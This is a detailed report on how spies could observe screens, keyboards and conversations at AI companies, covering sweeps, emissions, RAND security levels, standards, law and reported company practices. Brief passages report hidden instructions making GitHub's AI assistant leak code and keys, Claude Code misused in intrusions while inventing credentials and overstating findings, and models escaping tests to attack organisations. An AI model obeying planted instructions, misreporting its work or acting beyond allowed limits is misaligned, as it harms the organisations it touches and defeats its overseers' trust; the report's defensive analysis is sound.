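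Code editors and terminals can replace secrets with dots, and software can search for text that looks like an access key before a programmer shares the screen. These tools miss secrets in unfamiliar formats and do not hide the sound or movement of typing.

None of these measures protects what appears after login. Engineers have to be able to read code, research notes, chat messages and training results, so a camera with the same view can capture them too. A program on the laptop can also steal the token that keeps a session open, and it doesn't need the hardware key to do so. Overheard insights can't be expired or reset the way login credentials can.

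### What a sweep can and cannot find

During a sweep, searchers look behind furniture and inside sockets, and compare equipment with an inventory. They also scan the radio spectrum for signals that do not come from known devices. A non-linear junction detector sends radio waves at furniture and walls and detects the echoes that electronic parts produce at multiples of the original frequency. It can find a hidden device that is switched off, but it also reacts to ordinary electronics and sometimes to rusty metal.

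Continuous radio monitoring can catch a bug that transmits only in short bursts between sweeps. Phones, headphones and neighbouring networks produce many harmless signals, so someone has to investigate the alerts. Monitoring misses a recorder that stores sound on a memory card, like the one OpenAI staff found behind a television.

The tag in *RadKey* contains diodes and a transistor, so a junction detector should in principle find it even when nobody is beaming radio waves at it. *RadKey* also proposes equipment to detect unusual reflections from hidden tags, but the paper's countermeasures are untested.

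The timing of a sweep matters as much as the equipment. For a device that stays in a room for less time than the gap between sweeps:

chance of finding it = (days in place ÷ days between sweeps) × chance that a sweep detects it

Even a perfect monthly sweep would have only about a 7% chance of finding a recorder left for two days. An insider who knows the schedule could reduce that to zero. Surprise sweeps, and checks just before important meetings, avoid this problem.

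Searching a room will not find a distant passive receiver. An antenna in a neighbouring office collects waves that have already left the screen, which does not change the picture or the cable. The receiver's electronics may emit a faint signal of their own. According to Peter Wright's memoirs, MI5 used such signals to locate Soviet radio receivers during the Cold War, but the searchers had to get close enough and know which frequencies to expect. A telescope emits no radio signal, though its lens may reflect a searchlight or laser pointed at it. A company can instead measure how much its own screens leak outside the room, which reveals the exposure even if nobody is listening.

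### An engineer on a train

Suppose an engineer on a train uses a laptop with a privacy filter that darkens the screen for anyone viewing it from 35 degrees or more to the side. The screen is 60 cm from the engineer's eyes, and a neighbour's head is 50 cm to one side. The neighbour sees the screen at about 40 degrees, so it looks very dark. If the neighbour leans in by 20 cm, the angle falls to 27 degrees and the text reappears. Someone across the aisle, 110 cm to the side, is at about 61 degrees and sees almost nothing.

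The passenger behind has a better view, seeing the screen at about 10 degrees through the gap between the seats, from 1.5 m away. Code in 12-point type is close to the smallest text a person with normal sight can read at that distance, but a phone with a zoom lens could photograph it. After dark, the train window may also reflect the screen to the seat behind. If the window is 35 cm from the centre of the laptop, the reflected light leaves the screen at about 25 degrees, which the filter lets through.

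| Possible leak | With the filter and hardware key |
|---|---|
| Glance from the next seat | Mostly closed, unless the neighbour leans in |
| View from across the aisle | Mostly closed, though a camera may recover some of it in the dark |
| View from behind or in the window | Open |
| Login seen or heard | Closed, unless the attacker also takes the key or the account accepts another method |
| Sound or vibration of a long message | Open, though train noise may spoil it |
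| Typing picked up by a program on the laptop | Open |
| Radio emissions from the screen | Open in principle to someone with a receiver nearby |
| Phone call | Open |
| Theft of the unlocked laptop | Open until the session ends or someone cancels it |

A phone lying on a shared table for four could record vibrations from the engineer's keyboard. Nobody has tested Okada and colleagues' method on a moving train, where the table also shakes.

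The engineer could sit against the carriage wall so that no one can look from behind, and pull down the blind to remove the reflection. The remaining leaks depend mostly on what work the engineer chooses to do on the train. Reading a published paper gives away very little, but the filter and the key do almost nothing to protect an unreleased training method that someone explains over the phone.

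## What experts and security standards ask of AI developers

Tests can show how well a filter or a shielded room works, but not whether a particular company needs one. Nobody has reliable figures on how often spies watch or listen to AI developers, so most published advice relies on specialists' judgement. The most detailed advice comes from two RAND studies, one on model weights and one on algorithmic insights.

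### Two studies based on expert judgement

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report on model weights, although the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and six were government specialists in information security. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights. It generally includes a method only if there was a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented on it called it new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in secret. Only two of the 38 mainly concern information leaking out of a room: side-channel attacks, and eavesdropping and wiretaps.

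The experts also rated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. The scores RAND published are rough averages because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of exact numbers. RAND generally introduced each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs the defences against them only if it expects a capable state to attack.

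Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this approach to insights. Their main source was a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten others contributed separately, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence (spying through people) and three in hardware security. Only one specialised in radio attacks, and none was listed as a specialist in acoustics or cameras, so the judgements about emissions may depend on very few people. The workshop took place before the 2026 keystroke experiments and before OpenAI staff found the recorder in their conference room.

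Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 38 of their 44 attack methods as inherited from the 2024 report and six as new. But only 30 of the 2024 methods reappear under the same or a similar name. The other eight methods counted as inherited, including reading reflections and spying through other people's devices in the room, have no direct counterpart in the 2024 report. That report may have included some of them in broader categories, but the later list still names seven methods of watching, listening or picking up emissions, compared with two before.

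Readers cannot check how feasible the experts considered each of the seven. The text refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about how to divide secrets into separate compartments, and the report's list of tables includes no table of scores.

Two chapters also describe the scoring differently. One describes ratings from 1 to 5, while the other describes yes-or-no answers that the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. If half the experts answer "yes, an amateur could do this", the experts are divided, but that doesn't mean an amateur would succeed half the time. Without the scores, nobody outside the study can tell whether the experts strongly disagreed about radio emissions or mostly agreed that the risk was moderate.

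### Where each measure enters

The insight levels are cumulative, and each also includes the measures RAND listed for weights at the same level. The table shows the main insight-specific measures that would limit observation.

| Level | Against watching | Against listening and emissions | Limits on devices and places of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Secure disposal of documents | None | Company control of phones and laptops that can reach insights |
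| ISL3 | Blinds, films or partitions at windows, or no windows; clear desks | None | No personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Privacy filters on exposed screens | Shielded and soundproofed rooms, masking noise, radio monitoring | No outside devices in secure areas; remote work only from approved sites |
| ISL5 | Rooms built to SCIF standards | Rooms built to SCIF standards | No remote work on insights; possibly housing on site |

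ISL1 adds nothing in these categories. At ISL3, the clear-desk rule also covers photographs of whiteboards, and the company takes some devices apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers. At ISL4, staff may have their bags searched when they leave a secure area, and the offices where they handle insights have no Wi-Fi. At ISL5, employees may not discuss the protected insights outside approved areas, even in private conversation.

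Some measures come from the list for weights, which requires routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorised devices at level 3. Level 4 adds protection against eavesdropping and the simplest radio attacks, and level 5 adds stronger measures such as injected noise. But RAND wrote these requirements for the places that store weights. The additions for insights do not clearly require anyone to search ordinary meeting rooms for hidden recorders, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about hidden microphones there. A company could still read "premises" broadly and search those rooms.

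Construction takes the longest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL4 to start early on shielding and on rooms that block sight and sound. ISL5 could take years because it requires specialised construction, accreditation and perhaps government help. In 2024, RAND considered the equivalent level for model weights not yet possible to reach.

### Why a cheap filter comes so late

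Privacy filters first appear at ISL4, alongside shielded rooms, as part of the defence against foreign intelligence agencies. Under the 2024 rule they should appear earlier, since a stranger with no budget can read a screen over someone's shoulder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not explain the later placement.

One possible reason for the delay is that RAND defines its weakest attackers as people with no access to the organisation, who cannot stand behind someone in a locked office. That does not explain the delay for laptops used in cafés. Another possible reason is that the window rule at ISL3 also covers views from neighbouring spaces the company does not control, which reduces the need for filters. The experts may also have doubted the value of filters, which do little against someone directly behind the user.

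ISL4 makes filters a standard requirement for screens near walkways, in shared offices and in rooms that visitors use. This wording suggests a simpler explanation, that filters are already useful below ISL4 but only become compulsory at that level.

Even so, the framework doesn't require a filter until ISL4, which also bans work on insights from trains, cafés and other temporary places, where a filter is most useful. Engineers at that level have to stay in the office. At an ISL3 company, an engineer may still be able to read unreleased code on a train without a filter, unless the company's remote-work policy requires one.

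Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not present the levels as a checklist, and they deliberately do not rank the measures within each level. A company aiming for ISL2 can buy filters now. They cost little, and nothing else in the framework depends on them.

### The disagreement over physical measures

The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about advanced physical measures such as soundproofing, protection against side channels and rooms that block emissions. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that companies needed these measures or that the benefits justified the cost. Most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say how many people held each view.

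Differences in experience could explain much of this. Cybersecurity specialists learn from intrusions that leave traces in logs, but receiving a screen's radio emissions leaves none. Intelligence specialists may know of operations that remain secret. Many of the national security experts in RAND's 2024 study said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

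That is a good reason to take their view seriously, but outsiders cannot check it. "State attacks" also includes hacking, so the remark does not show that states often collect emissions. People who have spent their careers in shielded rooms may overestimate how much a company needs such rooms, and people who investigate hacked servers may underestimate attacks that don't involve servers.

Experts on both sides generally accepted that strong protection would improve security but be expensive and disruptive. They disagreed mainly over whether a company's insights were worth the trouble. That depends on what the company knows, how soon others will discover it, and whether a state is likely to make a serious attempt to get it.

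The 2024 study found the same pattern for weights. Opinions varied especially widely on side-channel attacks, and experts disagreed more about capable attackers than about weak ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Shielding would be a waste of money if the first group were right. If the second were right, it might still help against less capable agencies, but developers could not justify promising to keep out the most capable ones.

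### Cheaper ways in

The main objection to spending heavily on shielded rooms is that attackers have easier options. Participants in the 2025 study considered spying through people the most important threat. They rated attacks through exposed credentials, configuration errors, social engineering and compromised software as feasible even for amateurs.

Attackers can also steal code and secrets without visiting the office. According to earlier findings cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a previously unknown software flaw can cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and about 5.5 of every 1,000 changes uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub contain an unprotected secret. In 2025, researchers also showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's AI assistant leak code and cloud access keys from private projects. An attacker could have obtained whole passages of code this way instead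 of filming them one screen at a time.

AI has reduced the labour that hacking requires. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people made only a handful of decisions in each attack. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model sometimes made up credentials or overstated its findings. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

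A rational attacker would choose the cheapest method that works:

cost of theft = min(hacking, recruiting an insider, observing)

Suppose hacking a company would cost $100,000, recruiting an employee $500,000, and picking up signals from its screens in the next office $1 million, including the risk of arrest. Shielding that raises the last figure to $10 million wouldn't help, because the attacker would still hack the network. If the company then isolates its network and vets its staff, so that hacking and recruiting each cost $20 million, observing the screens becomes the cheapest option and shielding becomes much more valuable.

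These figures are invented, but the reasoning supports leaving shielding until late. Blinds, clear desks and sensible seating are still worth having, even at a company with a weak network, because a colleague's guest, a neighbour on a train or an employee with a phone may be able to see a screen with almost no effort.

The formula also leaves out some reasons a state might choose observation. A state may already own the equipment, so another operation would be cheap. It may prefer a method that leaves no trace, even if hacking costs less. It may also combine methods, for example by recruiting an employee to find out which room to listen to. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

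### What the SL5 Standard takes from the SCIF rules

RAND's levels describe protection in general terms, not as construction standards. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) try to turn the highest level, SL5, into specific requirements. They wrote this draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025. The group aims to make SL5 possible for AI companies by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on work that companies must start years ahead. It also treats AI research and software as critical assets, alongside model weights.

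For buildings, the draft borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's policy on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Thiergart and colleagues call any area where people or machines can reach protected information a "Red Zone". This includes offices, so engineers could read protected code only inside a Red Zone.

| Requirement for a Red Zone | What it would do about observation |
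|---|---|
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Closes gaps that let out sound |
| No windows, except where safety rules require them; those must stay shut and block light and radio | Stops telescopes and cameras outside |
| Soundproofing to the SCIF rules' Sound Group 3 or 4 | Makes speech unintelligible to an unaided listener outside |
| Radio shielding and filtered power | Reduces emissions through the air and along the mains |
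| Wired equipment only | Removes wireless headsets, keyboards and phones |
| Double doors that admit people under control, and at least two authorised people present | Makes it harder for an outsider to enter or an insider to work unseen |

The federal specifications rate the two sound groups at about 45 and 50 decibels. Someone outside a wall in the lower group may faintly hear loud speech but should not understand it. The ratings are based on what a person can hear with the unaided ear, so they are of little use for judging what a sensor pressed against the wall could pick up.

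Thiergart and colleagues adopt only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. A company concerned mainly with the theft of weights and keys would use a different subset from one also concerned with sabotage or stolen research, but the draft does not list the rules in each. A company that decides to protect only its weights might apply the strictest rules to its data centre and leave its researchers' rooms less protected from observation.

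The draft also leaves open several questions about emissions, including which TEMPEST zone applies to a Red Zone. Zoning accounts for how much a signal weakens before it reaches a place an eavesdropper could use, so a room in the middle of a guarded site may need less shielding than one that shares a wall with another tenant. An architect cannot know how much shielding to order until someone chooses the zone.

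Thiergart and colleagues also ask whether the metal enclosures around the computers that process the most sensitive models could provide less shielding than the National Security Agency specification they cite, which calls for about 100 dB at most radio frequencies. The room's shielding matters more for engineers' screens, which are outside those enclosures.

For the room, the draft refers to a government document, TEMPEST/1-92. According to its title, this document sets out laboratory tests for emissions, so it is poorly suited to guiding construction. The government's emission limits are secret, so a private company without access to them could build a shielded room and measure it, but could not show that the room met the limits.

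The draft would let the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building, whereas a government SCIF needs approval from a government accrediting official. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An executive under pressure to open a new research floor has a reason to accept a door seal that may be inadequate.

The SCIF rules also change. The draft cites the 2020 construction specifications, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) revised the chapter on spaces for staff from allied governments. That revision should matter little to most AI companies. The Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group, also refers to a modernisation of ICD 705 in January 2025. Thiergart and colleagues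 think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and extra rules for AI data centres and offices.

### NIST's controls

Most American companies that want a recognised list of security measures start with SP 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST also publishes three baselines, which are default selections of these measures for systems whose compromise would have a low, moderate or high impact. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as a set of additions to the catalogue.

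| Control | What it requires | Default baselines |
|---|---|---|
| IA-6 | Hide passwords as people type them | Low, moderate and high |
| SC-15 | Limit remote activation of meeting cameras and microphones, and show people in the room when they are on | Low, moderate and high |
| PE-5 | Keep unauthorised people from getting information from screens, printers and other output devices | Moderate and high |
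| PE-18 | Position equipment to limit damage and unauthorised access | High |
| PE-19 | Prevent leaks through electromagnetic emissions | None |
| RA-6 | Survey rooms for surveillance devices | None |

The two most relevant controls, on emissions and hidden devices, are therefore optional, so a company can meet the high baseline without measuring its screens' emissions or searching a meeting room. PE-19, the emissions control, covers only electromagnetic signals, so it does not address the sound of typing.

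An addition to PE-19 requires organisations to follow national policy on emissions according to how the government classifies or categorises the information. A private training method usually has no government classification, so an AI company has no obvious level of protection to aim for. Thiergart and colleagues address this by requiring TEMPEST measures in every Red Zone.

Data centres have a similar gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that current standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified settings. It advises companies to start from a proven baseline and add to it until a standard for AI data centres exists. Most AI companies will therefore have emissions controls only if someone chooses to add them.

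### What the law requires

The laws written for advanced AI cover model weights in much more detail than screens or conversations. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

The code expects signatories to plan for at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. One of its measures is to restrict access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces and inspect them regularly for unauthorised people or devices. A recorder behind a television would be an unauthorised device, but this measure concerns systems that hold unreleased weights, so it may not apply to a conference room. The code does not specifically mention shoulder surfing, views through windows, keystroke sounds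 or radio emissions.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not mention physical observation. A developer might reasonably include stolen passwords in its plans, because a password can give access to the system that stores the weights. An overheard research idea would fall outside the requirement.

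Trade secret law covers research ideas more directly. In the United States, a company can sue over a stolen secret only if it took reasonable measures to protect it. In 1970, a federal appeals court considered how far that duty extends to observation. Photographers had flown over an unfinished methanol plant owned by the chemical company DuPont and taken pictures for a client they would not name. The court ruled for DuPont. It thought a company might have to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but not an expensive cover over a construction site to block a spy plane.

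That decision applied Texas law, and courts decide case by case whether measures are reasonable. Blinds and clear desks seem closer to the fence, and a room shielded against radio eavesdropping to the costly cover. A judge today might well expect a company to have considered phones and smart glasses.

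## What AI companies are known to do

The law and the main security standards leave AI companies largely free to decide what to do about observation at work. The companies have published a few documents that touch on it and given reporters some general statements. Most specific details come from newspapers, which often cite anonymous sources.

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described counterintelligence training at AI companies. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) draws on that report but gets the name and age of the accused OpenAI engineer wrong, so its smaller details may be unreliable. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November Financial Times article that cited a person familiar with each company's plans.

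| Measure | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy screens on public transport; wiping whiteboards so that cleaners cannot read them | Leading AI companies, not named individually | Press report, October 2026 |
| Briefings on how foreign agents use sex to trap people | OpenAI | Press report, October 2026 |
| Turnstiles and walled-off areas; private and public meeting rooms in separate areas | OpenAI | Anonymous source, November 2026 |
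| Fingerprint scanners; limits on discussing projects in shared spaces | OpenAI | Press report, 2025 |
| Recruitment from the CIA | OpenAI | Anonymous source, November 2026 |
| Sweeps of offices for hidden devices | Anthropic | Company document, October 2024 |
| Layered office security and guest management | Anthropic | Company document, May 2025 |
| Recruitment from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles | Anthropic | Anonymous source, November 2026 |
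| Staff vetting and monitoring for insider risks | Anthropic | Company statement, November 2026 |
| A research building that other staff cannot enter | Meta | Press report, November 2026 |
| Software that looks for suspicious activity and document use by employees | Google | Press report, October 2026 |

The rule about privacy screens implies that staff may still work on trains. These measures include no limit on remote work, whereas RAND's fourth insight level would allow it only from approved sites. The Korea Daily also mentions training about company-branded clothing but doesn't explain the danger. A likely reason is that a stranger on a crowded train could use a logo to pick out a laptop worth reading.

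OpenAI's zones seem to have developed from a rule about conversation. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a policy called "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and who may discuss projects in shared spaces. Employees also need clearance for each project they work on, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. By November 2026, the Financial Times was describing "tented spaces" that wall off parts of the offices.

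Zones like these reduce the number of people who walk past any given screen, but they don't stop a colleague with clearance from photographing it with a phone. Keeping visitors' meeting rooms away from the research desks protects the desks more than it protects the meetings, and the recorder found at OpenAI was in a conference room.

Anthropic's sweeps are the only measure in the table aimed directly at hidden devices. NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that the company announced them in October 2024, along with an executive risk council and an in-house security team. Anthropic later confirmed that it had set up the council and team. It described the sweeps as using "advanced detection equipment and techniques".

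AI companies have publicly appointed some former intelligence and FBI officials. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on its board. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. In RAND's workshop, the experts from the intelligence community took soundproofing and shielding most seriously, so these appointees may push their companies towards such measures, but no public information shows whether they have.

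### What Anthropic's documents leave out

Anthropic groups its precautions into levels, and in May 2025 it activated the third, ASL-3. Its report on these protections lists six ways someone might attack the company. One is physical attack, which includes breaking into offices to steal equipment or "place surveillance implants", and coercing employees to help. The report does not mention shoulder surfing, cameras pointed at screens or keystroke inference.

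Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, was vaguer still. Its ASL-3 security standard listed "physical security" among several expected protections but did not describe it. The standard covered attacks by corporate espionage teams but not by state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, so it did not have to withstand the attackers with the longest record of planting such devices.

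Some of the ASL-3 measures would still hinder an observer. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a hardware key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission soon expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to copy, which would give the company time to notice. The limit doesn't protect a research idea that a visitor reads off a whiteboard and remembers.

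Work on securing rooms appears to have come after work on securing computers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic reports building a prototype of its main research systems as they would look under extreme security. The project mostly measured how much isolated networks would slow people down, and "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work." In the same update, Anthropic added a physical security goal, but for data centres. RAND advised companies facing state spies to start on shielded rooms early.

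By January 2027 Anthropic also wants to be close to having "eyes on everything" in its AI development. It plans to keep central records of all critical work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Such records might expose an employee who photographs files, as in the TSMC case, but not a camera across the street.

The roadmap does not mention observation of screens or keyboards either. Anthropic removed parts of the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, and the ASL-3 report covers only some of the company's controls. The lack of any mention shows that Anthropic has made no public commitment on the subject, but it is weak evidence about what happens in the company's offices.

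### Years of complaints at OpenAI

More is known about how security worked inside OpenAI, because people who were there have complained about it. Reuters spoke to five people familiar with the company's practices for *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which AsiaOne published. They said staff began raising concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

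The complaints were mainly about who could open which files. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), and anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and the messaging service Slack.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI also said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor any model weights. This limits the scope of the complaint but does not contradict it, because a repository without weights can still reveal a great deal about how the company trains its models.

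Anonymous sources may have grievances, and readers cannot tell how many of the five saw the same events. But other accounts are consistent with theirs. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, says that two employees emailed executives about weak security around model testing months before models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* recounts that employees had also voiced concerns after a hacker got into an internal staff forum in 2023, a breach that OpenAI did not make public.

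One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's account, in which 25% of its "product engineers" joined a sprint to find and fix weaknesses. The two accounts probably describe the same effort. A sprint is temporary, though, and the public descriptions cover computer systems but don't mention meeting rooms or screens.

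### Why wide access makes one screen more valuable

When every engineer can open every project, a spy who wants a particular project no longer has to find the people who work on it. Anyone's login will do. If a spy has a probability p of capturing a usable login from any one employee in a year, the chance of getting at least one from n employees is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person with access to a project has a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider see it. If 1,000 people can open the project, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%. If only the 20 people working on it can, the chance is 2%. These numbers are invented, and real employees are not equally careless, but restricting access helps even if nobody becomes more careful about working on trains.

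Wide access has less effect on what a captured screen reveals, because a photograph shows only a few dozen lines, whatever else the engineer could have opened. It matters more when the photographer is the employee, who can open and photograph one project after another.

In 2026, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal monorepo through one employee's ChatGPT account, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They had combined two software flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and this one was connected to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The whole attack took less than 72 hours. The researchers proposed one harmless change to prove that they had got in, and stopped without reading the source code.

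Hacktron's attack shows how much a single account can give access to. The researchers pointed out that employees can connect GitHub, Slack and email to the same tools. However, Hacktron used software flaws and did not watch anyone type. A password seen over a shoulder might not have been enough, for example if the account also required a hardware key.

The monorepo's size used to give it some protection. Reuters' sources thought its complexity might have put off some attackers, who would have had to find the valuable parts among a mass of dull ones. AI agents can now do that searching, so a spy with a few hours inside the repository can expect to find more than they would have a few years ago.

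### Working with coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes, runs and corrects code by following a person's instructions. Nobody appears to have measured how these agents change what an observer can collect from an engineer's desk, so we have to infer the effects from how people use the agents.

Engineers who rely on agents type less code and more prompts, which are probably the easiest part of their typing to recover from sound.

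Screens probably reveal more now that engineers use agents, which often display a plan, a running commentary and a summary of what they changed. Someone who glances at ten lines of training code may not understand them, but would need no expertise to understand a sentence explaining that a new method halved the cost of training. After a long task, such a summary may also stay on display while the engineer is at lunch. Static text is easier to capture with a slow-exposure camera or a radio receiver that averages frames. Automatic screen locks would help, although people who want to monitor an agent have a reason to turn them off.

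Some engineers may dictate their prompts, since speaking is faster than typing. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a 100-word prompt takes 40 seconds. A person at the next table can hear all of it without a microphone or software, and quiet keyboards don't prevent this.

People may need passwords less often if they log in once and leave agents to work for hours, but an unlocked laptop then becomes more dangerous. A thief who might find little in five minutes of searching unfamiliar folders may find the unreleased training code at once by asking the owner's agent where it is, unless the agent requires fresh approval.

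Agents could also move more work into public places. An engineer who only has to read an update and approve the next step can do that from a phone on the bus. The stories in the 2017 survey of shoulder surfing were mostly about phones on public transport.

### Costs for research and staff

Reuters' sources said that extra controls could take up engineering time, slow the work and complicate plans by OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public. Some measures, such as blinds and privacy filters, take almost no engineering time. Isolated networks take a lot, and in May 2026 Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within the next year or two. By October it was planning to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments. DePue's remark about speed is a much better explanation for reluctance to cut researchers off from the internet than for leaving a window uncovered.

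Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to learn from one another. EconoTimes cites Reuters as saying that fairly open research practices help these companies recruit and encourage creative work. Under a rule like OpenAI's tenting, two teams could spend weeks on the same failed idea because neither is allowed to mention it at lunch. Outsiders cannot count such losses, and the companies may not be able to either.

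Espionage training extends to employees' private lives. The Korea Daily describes OpenAI briefings on how Russia tried to recruit American diplomats by sending women to their hotel rooms with champagne, and later by alternating between women and men. An engineer travelling to a conference may reasonably want such a warning but resent an employer's interest in who visits their room. In a filing before its share sale, Anthropic warned that states and competitors might put pressure on staff after they join, a risk that gives it a reason to keep watching people it has already vetted.

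Fingerprint scanners add another worry, because an employee whose stored fingerprint leaks cannot change it like a password.

The sharpest objections are about who comes under suspicion. Design & Reuse, a chip-industry website, reported in July 2025 that several unnamed insiders and observers feared OpenAI's new policies might alienate employees of Asian descent or lead to scrutiny based on nationality. OpenAI said the changes were not a response to any single incident. The arrest of a Saudi engineer in 2026 could extend the same suspicion to other colleagues from abroad.

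Automated monitoring can make this worse even if it is accurate. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones in a year. About 50 innocent people will then face questions in the search for one spy. If the software treats foreign travel or calls to relatives abroad as warning signs, most of those 50 are likely to be immigrants.
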